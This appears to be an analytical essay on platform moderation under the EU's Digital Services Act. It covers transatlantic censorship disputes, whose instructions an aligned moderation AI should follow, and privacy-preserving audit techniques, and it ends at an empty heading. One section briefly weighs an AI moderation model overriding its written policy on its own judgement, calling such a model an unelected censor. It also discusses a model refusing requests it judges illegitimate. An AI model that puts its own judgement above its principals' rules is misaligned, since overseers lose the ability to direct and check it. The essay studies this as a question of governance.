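On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that is much harder to classify. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed shows users more and more of a subject once they take an interest in it. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, especially if they are young or already vulnerable. It criticises how TikTok assessed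 this risk and what it did to reduce it. TikTok has the right to respond before the Commission decides.

The complaint is about repetition, which is a matter of design. No single video in the rabbit hole has to be illegal or even unpleasant. But the Commission explains the harm by the videos' subject matter, so a remedy could easily end up depending on their content.

Suppose eight of the next ten videos in a user's feed are about the protest at police headquarters. A rule that no subject may take up more than three videos in ten would remove five of them, and it would limit videos about football or baking in the same way. TikTok would need a model to sort videos by subject, but officials would not have to choose any subjects. If the limit applied only to a list of subjects, such as sadness and body image, many people would think it sensible. The same software would work just as well with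 "criticism of the police" on the list, and users would notice only that they were seeing less of it.

Even the list about mental health could catch the wrong videos, because a model that detects sadness would probably also flag a video by someone describing their recovery from depression, or by a mother mourning a son who died in a police cell. The Commission could avoid most of this by asking for changes that don't depend on a video's subject, such as a reset button or a general limit on repetition. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

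| Dispute | Who demanded what | Alleged breach | Did the remedy depend on viewpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X fine | The Commission: honest ticks, a usable advertising archive, public data for researchers | Deceptive design and two transparency duties | No |
| French investigation | Paris prosecutors: the recommendation algorithm and data on all posts, according to X | Tampering with a data system, and later offences involving Grok's images | No remedy yet |
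| Breton's 2024 letter | One commissioner: precautions around a live interview with Trump | None yet, only possible "spillovers" | Not in its wording, but one candidate's interview prompted it |
| TikTok's feed | The Commission: better assessment and reduction of the harm from repetition | Duties to assess and reduce risks | No, but it could depend on subject |

### The charge of a ten-year censorship campaign

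The House Judiciary Committee looked well beyond X, subpoenaing ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments. It concluded that the European Commission had spent a decade pressing platforms to suppress lawful political speech. It argues that because platforms mostly apply one set of rules everywhere, the rules Europeans demand also suppress Americans' speech.

Some of the Committee's documents support a narrower version of this claim. In 2022 the Commission asked several platforms to check an American film about vaccines and explain in writing what they had done about it. YouTube then removed the film and told the Commission it had done so. The Committee doesn't establish that the film complied with YouTube's rules, but YouTube's users had no way to know that an official's question had preceded the removal. Israel's Cyber Unit also sends platforms requests about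 specific content.

The documents also cast doubt on how free companies were to decline the EU's voluntary schemes. Google employees wrote that they didn't "really have a choice" about joining meetings on disinformation. In 2024 the Commission published election guidelines that it presented as best practice. According to Meta's notes, the official in charge of DSA enforcement told platforms that any alternatives to the guidelines had to be "equal or better". Because that official can recommend fines, companies will probably treat the guidelines as rules. Several of the guidelines call for making disinformation less visible, and much disinformation is legal.

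These documents are weaker evidence of a campaign against conservatives. The Committee found that TikTok's internal guide for Slovakia's 2023 election treated "There are only two genders" as hate speech. That rule does depend on viewpoint, but the guide shows only what TikTok decided to remove while the Commission was pressing it about the election, not that the Commission asked for this. TikTok also recorded that changes to its worldwide rules in 2024 were "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA. The connection is real, because the law lists changing a platform's rules as one way to reduce risks, but TikTok chose the wording. The Committee also emphasizes a handbook for moderators that mentions "populist rhetoric" and "political satire", but it gives the handbook's full title, which shows that it concerns violent extremism, only in a footnote.

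One of its charges against the X decision, that the Commission fined X for refusing to hand over data about Americans, is probably a misreading. Jackson and Szóka reply that X had turned away American researchers who wanted to study risks in the EU. The relevant page is partly blacked out, so the published text can't fully settle the question.

Euronews reported that the Commission called the Committee's allegations "pure nonsense" and "completely unfounded", and pointed to Europe's high rankings for freedom of expression. In 2025, the Commission answered similar accusations by saying that the DSA had helped users overturn millions of unjustified removals, according to CADE's *Brussels rebukes US over claims of EU censorship*. The right to appeal removals benefits lawful speech, and American law gives users no comparable right. But that right doesn't resolve the question about the film, because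 officials can still use private meetings to encourage removals that nobody knows to appeal.

The House Judiciary Committee's Democratic members took a more careful position on an earlier version of the report. Their *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act* argues that national governments in the EU account for a tiny share of removal requests, but accepts that there may be legitimate concerns about platforms removing too much in future. The small share is a weak defence on its own, because a regulator that gets a platform to change one rule can affect millions of posts without requesting any removals.

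Both sides could learn more from what was said in the meetings. The Committee counts over 100 at which the Commission could have pressed platforms about their rules, but it has mostly published a selection of agendas, emails and the companies' own notes. The Commission attended them all and could publish its minutes. It has called the charge of censorship "pure nonsense". The charge would be much weaker if the minutes showed officials asking about procedures, but the Commission would need a better reply if officials had asked about films.

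## Whose instructions should an aligned moderation system follow?

European and American officials have argued over who may look inside a platform and who may tell it what to do. Better technology won't settle the second argument. AI researchers call a system aligned when it reliably pursues the right goals, but a moderation model that hid the protest post because the minister wanted it hidden would be fully aligned with the minister.

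### What "aligned" leaves open

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of making a system do what it should from the normative problem of deciding what it should do. He doubts that engineers can solve the first and then add any values they like. Many systems learn by maximising a reward, which suits moral theories that maximise something, such as total happiness. Rights are harder to build in, because they rule out doing certain things to a person even when doing them would raise the total. A moderation model trained to minimise an overall penalty has the same difficulty, since it will remove one person's lawful post whenever that lowers the total penalty.

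Gabriel also lists six things that "aligned" can mean, and they can require different actions even when there is only one principal. Suppose the platform's head of policy tells the model to remove "posts that could lead to violence outside police buildings".

| The model follows his... | Meaning | Protest post |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he literally says | Comes down, because any crowd could lead to violence |
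| Expressed intentions | What he means | Stays up, if he meant calls for violence |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Comes down, if he has usually approved such removals |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | Stays up, if he has no objection to a peaceful vigil |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Unclear, since removal might spare him a fight with the ministry |
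| Values | What the model morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Depends on whose values |

Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, because they can combine some obedience to a principal with limits on what the principal may ask. But someone has to choose the principles. He thinks people who reasonably disagree need a fair way to choose them, and that looking for the one true morality would not help.

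Whether a system is misaligned can depend on whose goals it is supposed to follow. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, including everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model is doing what he wants and social alignment has failed, though the code and its effects could be identical in both cases.

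Making society the principal sounds like the way out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out a common view of how this would work, on which a system with several principals should satisfy their combined preferences. The trouble is that preferences don't always combine. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank the options for the protest post:

- The first would leave it up, or failing that demote it, or failing that remove it.
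- The second fears disorder and would demote it, or failing that remove it, or failing that leave it up.
- The third wants it removed but hates secret restrictions, so it would rather leave the post up than demote it.

Two thirds of users can prefer leaving a post up to demoting it, two thirds can prefer demoting it to removing it, and two thirds can prefer removing it to leaving it up. Whatever the platform does, two thirds would prefer another option. Korinek and Balwit trace this puzzle to Condorcet, who described it in 1785, and cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method of combining rankings avoids such problems, except letting one person dictate the result.

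Korinek and Balwit keep the concept of social alignment because people agree about some comparisons. If the post had given the chief's home address and urged readers to burn the house down, nearly everyone would rank removing it above leaving it up. Under their definition, a system is socially aligned as long as it never contradicts the rankings that society generally shares. Societies often write those rankings down as rights. The minister's request would fail this standard in a society that broadly agrees officials may not silence peaceful critics, but the standard wouldn't settle whether the post should appear above a video about baking.

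### Three corners and no single master

In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), Yale law professor Jack Balkin describes the parties who compete to fill that gap. The older picture of free speech had two, a government and a speaker, and Balkin adds the companies that run the internet's infrastructure. States still regulate speakers directly, with fines and prison, but they also press companies to regulate speech for them. Companies govern speakers through terms of service and software. Speakers, among whom he includes newspapers, protesters and trolls, push back by campaigning against both.

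Pressure along one side of the triangle tends to increase pressure along the others. When companies get better at finding and removing posts, governments ask for more removals, and companies build more capacity to satisfy them. A company then "can no longer pretend" that it can't do what a government wants. Balkin discusses Germany's NetzDG law, which gave social networks 24 hours after a complaint to take down manifestly unlawful posts. He describes the companies as a private bureaucracy that carries out the state's speech policy because the state lacks the technical means to do so itself.

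Making the state, the company or its users the principal leaves the other two with most of their power. If the company's owner is in charge, a minister can still call to apply pressure. If the state is in charge, the company's staff still interpret its orders, as Weibo's managers did when they told censors not to overdo it. Courts can't simply side with "free speech", because companies and users both claim it. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects companies to be the main winners when those claims conflict, and to use their own speech rights against regulation, including regulation meant to protect users' speech.

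Six candidates could still claim the right to instruct the model. If the country's law respects international human-rights limits on speech rules, they would probably treat the protest post like this:

| Candidate | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government of the day | Remove it | The post attacks one of its own officials |
| Courts applying published law | Leave it up, perhaps after Saturday | Peaceful criticism is lawful, but a ruling takes time |
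| Platform's owner | Leave it up until the minister calls | One post earns little, and a quarrel with a ministry may cost a lot |
| Author | Leave it up and show it widely | She wants a crowd |
| Readers | Each decides differently | Some want to attend, and others want no politics in their feed |
| Independent board | Leave it up, perhaps months later | It has no stake in the police, but it hears few cases |

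Four of the six would leave the post up, at least initially. They disagree more about how many people should see it, and how soon.

### An elected government or a private owner

Voters can dismiss a government but not Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. Balkin likens the big platforms to a nineteenth-century autocracy that protects basic freedoms and pays only limited attention to public opinion. They waive their rules when convenient and make exceptions for powerful users. According to *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions*, by González Mama, Zara and colleagues, companies first wrote these rules to keep out anything that might put off advertisers. A minister who answers to parliament could fairly say that he has a better claim than the platforms to decide what counts as incitement. He may also know things the platform doesn't, such as an armed group's plan to attack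 the vigil.

The argument for following his instructions is weak for the protest post, though, because he is a party to the dispute and the post helps voters decide whether to dismiss him. Korinek and Balwit imagine an altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf. He becomes a dictator if he misjudges what society wants or society changes its mind, and the danger is greatest where no democratic process can correct him. A government elected two years ago is in the same position as the altruist if it can control what people hear about it before the next election.

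The minister's supporters can rightly reply that most moderation has nothing to do with him, since the government isn't a party to disputes about fraud or bomb-making instructions. On those subjects, an elected legislature has a strong claim to set the rules by passing a law, which the opposition can debate and which will also bind later governments. Winning an election doesn't give a minister the same authority to choose a threshold for one Saturday. Even a voter who likes the present minister has reason to want this distinction, because she can't be sure which party will run the police next year.

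The principle that nobody should judge their own case also applies to the owner. Balkin favours laws that promote competition between platforms, give users a fair process when a company restricts them, and require the company to act in good faith with their data. On those matters the company is the interested party, so the elected legislature should prevail.

The owner has a better case on rules that no state could write. American cities can't ban most hate speech in their parks. Balkin thinks a platform under the same constraints would fill with abuse, and many people would leave. It couldn't personalise feeds either, because choosing what will interest someone means choosing by content. A gardening forum could remove the protest post as off-topic, and nobody would sensibly call this censorship.

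A platform where most of the city talks is different, because fear of liability can lead its owner to collateral censorship. Even a company that believes in civil liberties may decide that co-operating with a government is more profitable. Balkin proposes competition. If the public expects platforms to ban hate speech, he writes, "it is important to have many Facebooks, not a single one". Economists would object that users flock to the largest network. He replies that people can belong to several networks at once, as migrants keep ties to several countries. Belonging to several networks helps someone reading the news more than someone who has to reach the whole city quickly.

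### Judges and boards

Courts hear both sides and give reasons in public, and in a healthy system a minister can't sack a judge for ruling against him. But courts can't supervise moderation day to day, because users in the EU alone contest far more decisions than any court system could hear. The law also doesn't cover most of what moderators do, such as deciding how much spam to allow.

A legislature can have companies apply the law first and leave judges to hear disputes. Balkin sees this arrangement as reviving an old problem. When European rulers licensed printing presses, authors could not publish until an official gave permission, so delay always favoured the state. A platform that removes a post first and reviews it later puts its author in a similar position. A court could rule entirely in her favour and restore the protest post on Monday, but the vigil would have taken place two days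 earlier. Keeping a disputed post up during the review, unless it poses an immediate danger, would let her benefit from the delay instead, but some harmful posts would also stay up longer.

Meta's Oversight Board was meant to be faster than a court and more independent than the company. It doesn't sell advertising or run a police force. But its decision on the Cuban video, the closest case to the protest post, came the year after a news outlet posted the video. Meta funds the Board through a trust and can decline its general recommendations, or accept one and do little about it, as it did with the recommendation on counting government requests.

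González Mama and colleagues object to bodies of this kind because the test of whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate was designed for states. A company may remove lawful posts for business reasons or as an exercise of its own free speech, so the test can't simply carry over to it. They also argue that states can't hand private companies their duty to protect human rights.

The Board's defenders can argue that it needn't settle many cases if each decision changes a rule. Meta could add the Cuban post to its training examples, and one ruling would then affect thousands of posts. That would make the Board useful in the way an appeal court is. To be the system's principal, it would have to approve thresholds and prompts every week, and it would soon need oversight itself.

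### Speakers and readers

The person who wrote the protest post has the most to lose from its removal, but a system that took instructions from speakers would also have to obey spammers and harassers. Balkin adds that attention is the scarce resource online. Almost anyone can publish, so a speaker who could dictate her own reach would be taking up other people's time. She has a stronger claim to fair treatment, meaning that the platform tells her what it did and why, and hears her objection promptly. This claim doesn't make her the principal, but it limits what any principal may do to her and rules out secretly demoting her post.

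The argument for following readers' instructions is simpler, because if one reader hides the protest post, everyone else can still see it. Middleware would let readers make such choices in detail. It is software that sits between a platform and its users and filters or ranks posts as each user prefers. Daphne Keller explains the idea in *Lawful But Awful and the Future of Social Media with Daphne Keller*, an interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet. She cites a paper by Francis Fukuyama and others at Stanford that compares the largest platforms' power over public debate to a loaded gun on a table, which people can want out of reach without having to prove that its owner is misusing it.

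Middleware has two main versions. In a federated network, many small servers exchange posts, no company controls the whole, and each server or user sets their own preferences. In the other, YouTube or Facebook keeps its users and their posts but must let outside firms offer alternative ranking and moderation. Keller imagines subscribing to a YouTube with no baseball, extra coverage of the Philadelphia Eagles, and a filter against sexism from the League of Women Voters. She likes this approach partly because American law prevents the government from banning most lawful material that people find unpleasant. Middleware lets them see less of it without the government or Zuckerberg deciding for everyone.

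She has also criticised the proposal, and considers privacy one of its important problems. A filter has to process a reader's feed to sort it, and the feed may include things that friends meant only for that reader and never agreed to share with another company. The choice of filter can also be revealing. A prosecutor might want a list of everyone who subscribes to "more news about police misconduct", and middleware could leave such lists with dozens of small firms that have fewer lawyers than Meta.

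Letting people choose their own filters could also fragment public debate. If the police chief's supporters all filter out the protest and his critics see little else, the two groups may no longer argue about the same events. Balkin answers a similar objection to his idea of many Facebooks. He accepts that public conversation now depends on social media, but thinks this is why a few companies shouldn't organise all of it. His reply is persuasive about power but less so about polarisation, which would depend largely on whether people chose filters by politics or, like Keller, by sport.

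Moderation is also expensive, and it's unclear who would pay an independent firm to do it. Many readers may never choose a moderator. If 90,000 of the 100,000 people who could see the protest post keep the standard settings, the owner still decides for those 90,000. Keller thinks engineers can at least work on these problems, whereas many rival proposals face obstacles under the US Constitution.

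Some posts hurt people who aren't reading them, which is a harder limit on letting readers choose their own filters. A filter doesn't protect the chief if a thousand strangers choose to see his home address. Gabriel's doubts about revealed preferences apply here too, because people get used to what they have. A reader whose feed has never shown criticism of the police may not think to ask for it.

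### Dividing the authority

Each candidate is good at something different, so the most plausible arrangement divides the work among them. Published law, as courts interpret it, sets the outer limits. The platform makes house rules within those limits, and readers adjust what they see within the house rules. This resembles Korinek and Balwit's partial agreement, which sets firm rules where society has a settled view and allows freedom elsewhere.

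The law permits the protest post, the public rule against incitement doesn't cover it, and each reader can decide whether to see it. The main practical advantage of this order is that the minister has no place in it except through a new law or a court. His phone call becomes a breach that someone could in principle identify, even if the platform was willing to comply.

The layers will sometimes conflict. When a house rule clashes with the law, a court should decide. When a reader wants to see something the platform has demoted, the platform could let her lift the demotion, since nobody else's feed would change. She shouldn't be able to restore a post removed for publishing someone's address. An independent appeals body is well suited to settling disputes over whether a house rule covers a post, as long as it can act before the post is out of date. Nobody has a good answer for conflicts between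 countries. A platform can limit a block to the countries where the post is illegal, but Balkin points out that governments may want worldwide removal, partly because people can easily disguise their location.

It matters who administers even the outermost layer. Platforms detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints. Hardly anyone thinks these images should stay up, and Keller sees the attraction of central control here. She is still reluctant to let a government control access to the database, because it would then decide which platforms were trustworthy and hold a list of content that must be hidden. The same list could also include fingerprints of political images, such as a protest poster.

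Someone also has to check that each layer keeps to its role, and a regulator that does this might start giving instructions itself. Whether it can avoid this depends on what it checks. As with reporting laws, it can establish, without judging any post, that the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.2 without an announcement. It might then order the platform either to restore 0.5 or to announce 0.2. This order is an instruction, but its content comes from an existing rule.

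A regulator that asks whether a platform has done enough about unrest has to supply the standard itself. González Mama and colleagues object to the vaguer duties in European and British law for this reason. Without ordering any removal, the state requires a company to reduce a risk, lets it choose how, and can penalise it if the result is inadequate. Deleting lawful posts may be the company's safest choice, and the state never has to show that deleting them was necessary. González Mama and colleagues argue that any legal duty affecting users' speech should pass the tests that apply to a direct restriction.

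Keller made a related point early in 2023, before the EU had named the platforms its strictest rules would cover. She expected regulators and companies to negotiate behind closed doors over plans for reducing risk. She thought well of the officials who would be involved at first, "but who knows what will be asked for down the road?"

### The orders that AI companies publish

Makers of general-purpose models have already had to write down whose instructions come first. They wrote these rules for chatbots and software agents, not for moderation, but platforms can also build moderation filters on these models.

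OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values: "faithfulness to human intent", minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever the developers allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

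Governments have no level of their own in that order. A ministry that built a filter on an OpenAI model would presumably have a developer's authority, like any other customer. A government that wanted more would have to pressure OpenAI, which has a stated reason to listen. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, listed maintaining the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals.

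OpenAI also doesn't ask the model to work out what society needs. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that the model should follow the chain of command instead of pursuing that goal by itself. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, OpenAI wants direct alignment inside limits that people have set with society in mind. There is a good argument for this in moderation, because a model that overrode the written policy whenever it thought society would benefit would be an unelected censor whose rules users couldn't look up. However, a model that follows the written policy would also apply a bad one faithfully. If a platform added the sentence about police buildings to its policy, the model would probably flag the protest post, unless one of OpenAI's own boundaries prevented this.

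凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report on OpenAI's update, notes that Anthropic also guides its models with written principles, which it calls a constitution. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 has an order similar to OpenAI's, with Anthropic first, then "operators" who build on the model, then users. These categories depend on someone's role in the conversation, so a government agency that builds on the model is an operator. But Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI does. It wants the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, the model should consider whether the power comes from a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether its holder acts openly.

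The minister's request would do badly on all three counts, so in theory the Anthropic model is more likely to protect the post. The elected government's supporters could object that a private company has taught a machine to judge whether their minister is legitimate. That objection would be reasonable if the model refused to apply a law that parliament had passed and the courts had upheld, but it is weaker if the model refused a secret favour. In practice the model would seldom face that choice, because the minister would speak to the platform, and the platform would write the policy. A filter that receives only a policy and a post has no information about who asked for the extra sentence.

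## Can inspection be designed to inform without giving control?

An inspector can check a platform's thresholds from its settings history, without seeing any posts or their authors' names. Laws can restrict who may request more information and how they may use it, and software can restrict what leaves the platform's computers.

### Seven legal safeguards

The inspector should be independent of ministers and prosecutors. With a fixed term, her own budget and a legal duty to keep raw records secret, she can refuse to tell a police minister how posts about the police score, and a prosecutor can't use her audit to collect names. In 2022 the DRCF, a group of British regulators, suggested accrediting auditors. But her independence also makes it hard for voters to remove her if she does the job badly. Her duty of secrecy would also need an exception for threats to life, which officials would be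 tempted to widen.

Requiring an inspector to state a specific purpose stops her from browsing. If she wants to know whether the incitement threshold changed in the two weeks before a protest, she can justify asking for the history of settings but not for the posts. However, the platform learns what she suspects from such a precise request, and she has to file another one if she finds something unexpected in the records. A vague purpose such as "assessing risks to public security" avoids both problems but protects nobody, since it covers almost any post about the police.

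Requiring court approval for user-level data keeps a prosecutor from using the regulator as an easier way to get users' names. The judge would ask whether a statistic could be used instead. Approval takes time, though, and the judge normally hears only from the side that wants the data, because the users don't know about the request. The state would have to pay someone to argue for them.

A public log of the regulator's queries guards against private pressure. If it showed three queries about posts on the police in the week before a protest, journalists could ask why. But the platform can read the log too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a platform that knows the auditor's reference data can always choose a model that appears both fair and honest when checked against that data, provided such a model exists. The regulator could publish the subject and legal basis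 of each query immediately, but hold back the test posts until the audit is over.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, has a public log of its moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes the first large-scale audit of the network's default moderation system, which required no privileged access because the log is public. But government officials, including police ministers, can read the log as easily as researchers can.

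Regulators should also report missed violations and wrongful removals side by side, because a platform penalized for only one kind of error will shift its threshold to avoid that error. Missed violations are harder to find. If one in 1,000 posts left up breaks the rules, a random sample of 1,000 contains one violation on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Inspectors could sample more of the posts the model scores high and correct for this when they estimate the total, but they would learn little about the violations it scores low.

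Publishing every state removal request, including those made under the platform's own rules, would expose the minister's telephone call if someone recorded it. Trujillo and colleagues mention that oversight bodies worry transparency reports may not fully cover platforms' dealings with law enforcement. If the agency and the platform each published a list, anyone could spot a request that appeared in only one, but a call both sides wanted to hide would appear in neither. Publication can also harm people, for example by drawing attention to a victim's intimate pictures, so the lists should give the agency, date, legal basis and outcome but leave out the post.

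The platform also needs a right to contest a demand before it hands anything over, especially if the demand looks like retaliation. A rich company could use this right to delay an honest audit for years. To prevent this, the law could make the company disclose its settings at once and let it withhold only user-level data while a court decides. But a platform may not think its users' privacy is worth a lawsuit, so users' organisations should be able to contest demands as well.

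### Sending the question to the data

Technical separation means that the auditor never receives the records. The platform keeps them on a server it controls and gives the auditor invented records with the same structure. The auditor writes a program that works on the invented records and submits it. Once someone has approved the program, the server runs it on the real records and returns only the answer, such as the number of posts removed for incitement on Tuesday.

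Even a total can identify someone. If an auditor asks how many posts the platform removed, then asks again leaving out one user's posts, the difference shows how many of hers it removed. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. For any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one post, and for any possible result, it guarantees that

P(result | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result | D′)

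A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. For a simple count, the standard method adds an error with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the average error is 2, so a true count of 80 might come out as 78 or 83, which hardly matters, while a true count of 1 might come out as −1 or 4, from which a prosecutor could learn almost nothing about one author. An auditor could average out the noise by repeating a question, so each answer uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget". A person who wrote many of the posts has less protection unless the guarantee covers all of them together.

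These methods protect a post's author from the prosecutor, but the minister can still learn what he needs. Suppose he asks what share of the posts calling for gatherings outside police buildings score above 0.2, and the server returns 85%. That figure identifies nobody, but he can use it to decide which threshold to request. To prevent this, someone has to be able to refuse such queries.

### The Christchurch Call pilot

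In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by bringing governments and technology companies together in the Christchurch Call, which aims to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Members promised to examine whether algorithms lead users towards such content, but this required data that companies were reluctant to share. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a project with OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software lets researchers query data remotely.

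*OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, reports that the first phase ended in November 2023. Four outside researchers had queried data from LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion. According to OpenDP, which supplied the privacy software, LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn set the privacy budget. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn distributed content more evenly.

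The pilot produced findings without giving the researchers the underlying data. The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight, but two willing platforms and four researchers are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Rawhiti-Connell, in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*, noted at the start that Meta, Google and TikTok had not joined. The researchers also studied recommendations, so the pilot didn't test whether outsiders could check removals. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) says the participants would still like to build a global research network.

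In the pilot, the companies could review each program before it ran. A platform with something to hide could reject a question that might expose it, so a compulsory audit would need someone else to decide which questions to allow. If the regulator approved its own questions, nobody could stop it from asking them on the minister's behalf. A small panel including a judge and someone who represents users might be safer, though slower.

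### Proving a score without revealing the model

An auditor who receives only an answer must trust that the server ran the right program on the right model. A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of that trust. The platform first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a result came from those weights.

Twitter published its recommendation algorithm in 2023 but not the weights, so outsiders couldn't check how it ranked posts. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that could produce proofs for a 48-million-parameter model used in Twitter's recommendations. One proof took about 359 seconds to make and 22 milliseconds to check. A platform could therefore prove some of its rankings to millions of people, but at that speed it could not prove every ranking.

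In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used such proofs for a "censorship audit", which tests whether a recommender ranks an item lower than the model's own scores imply. They tried it on a small film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings. Estimating a film's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and getting within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone manipulated the training data. If a platform had trained its model to give protest posts low scores, the proof would still confirm that the platform had used that model faithfully.

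Language models are much larger, but proofs for them have become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token (a word or part of a word) 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, partly because of better hardware. At that rate, proving one run of a 32-billion-parameter model on a policy and a post totaling 1,000 tokens would take 15 to 24 seconds, so an audit of 1,000 posts would take between four and seven hours. The Sable system doesn't yet hide the weights, but the paper compares it with FlashProve, which includes zero knowledge and has a similar proving time per active parameter.

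Regulators will also need procedures for using the proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes one and demonstrates it on a financial example. Industry case studies are still to come.

The commitment might be more useful than the proof for the protest post. If a platform had to publish a daily fingerprint of its weights, policy text and thresholds, lowering the review threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would change the fingerprint. The public would learn that something had changed on Tuesday, and the regulator could ask what it was. Large platforms may change settings so often that a new fingerprint would attract no attention, so a separate fingerprint for each policy would be more informative.

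### An audit of 1,000 removals

Suppose a platform removed 500,000 posts in three months. It publishes a commitment to the full list, and a public source of random numbers then picks 1,000, so the platform can't choose flattering examples. Independent reviewers work inside the secure environment. They see each post, its context and the rule that the platform applied, but not the account name. They find that 80 of the removals broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, an estimated error rate of 8%. The 95% interval is

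0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.08 ± 0.017

or about 6.3% to 9.7%. Across all 500,000 removals, that means roughly 32,000 to 48,000 mistakes. The regulator receives the number 80 and never sees a post or an author's name. The reviewers do read the posts, some of which may identify their authors, so they need a duty of secrecy like the inspector's.

Appeals can be used to check a platform's error rate without taking a sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. In its example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3%, then reverses 47,000 of 1 million removals on appeal, or 4.7%. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were correct in the first place.

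A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform's decisions were right, because many users never appeal and the platform can reduce the number by granting fewer appeals. EU law doesn't yet support this check well either. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the law neither defines the accuracy that platforms must report nor requires them to set a target in advance.

Even a well-run sample could miss what the minister did. If the platform had removed 300 posts about the protest, the sample would contain 0.6 of them on average and would have a 55% chance of containing none. The 8% figure would look the same with or without his intervention.

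Small groups cause a similar problem. If 2% of the removed posts were in a particular dialect, the sample would contain about 20 of them. If six of those were wrongly removed, the estimate for that dialect would be 30%, with an interval of roughly 12% to 54%. An estimate within 5 points would require about 320 posts in the dialect. Finding them would mean labelling posts by dialect, which would create a record that could reveal the posters' ethnic origins. Software could do the labelling inside the secure environment and delete the labels afterwards.

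The sample also leaves out demoted posts, because the platform didn't remove them. Auditors could sample those separately, but they would have to estimate how many people would otherwise have seen each one. Posts that people were too frightened to write leave no record. A government could reduce the number of wrongful removals by arresting a few organisers, because fear would lead other people to write fewer protest posts, leaving fewer to remove. Surveys might detect that fear, although frightened people may not answer honestly.

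### What happens in real audits

The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act were often less informative than this example. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared platforms' risk assessments with their auditors' reports. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. A sample of 25 may be enough to check whether a platform sends a required notice every time, but it would give a poor estimate of how many removals are wrongful. If 8% of removals were wrongful, about one in eight samples of 25 would contain none, and a sample with two would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26%.

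Some reports don't explain their methods well enough for outsiders to judge them. Deloitte said it had used mathematical models to choose sample sizes but didn't name the models. Sekwenz and colleagues praise Snapchat, whose own risk assessment described daily random samples with a 5% margin of error.

Reviewers also need context. A reply such as "yes, let's do that" may be harmless or may endorse an antisemitic comment above it. A TikTok video might combine German text, spoken French and English hashtags, and no single reviewer may understand all of it. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that at least two people judge each post, with a panel to settle disagreements. They also warn that dividing a sample by language, country and type of content can leave too few posts in each group, which makes errors that affect minorities harder to find.

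Auditors who start late may also miss posts that have since disappeared. Research has found that about 2% of tweets became unavailable each month during the first 18 months. At that rate, an auditor who started six months after an election might miss about 12% of the posts. The missing posts probably wouldn't be a random sample, since platforms remove some and frightened users delete others. The platform could keep copies for auditors, but a hostile government could demand them too.

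### When the government turns hostile

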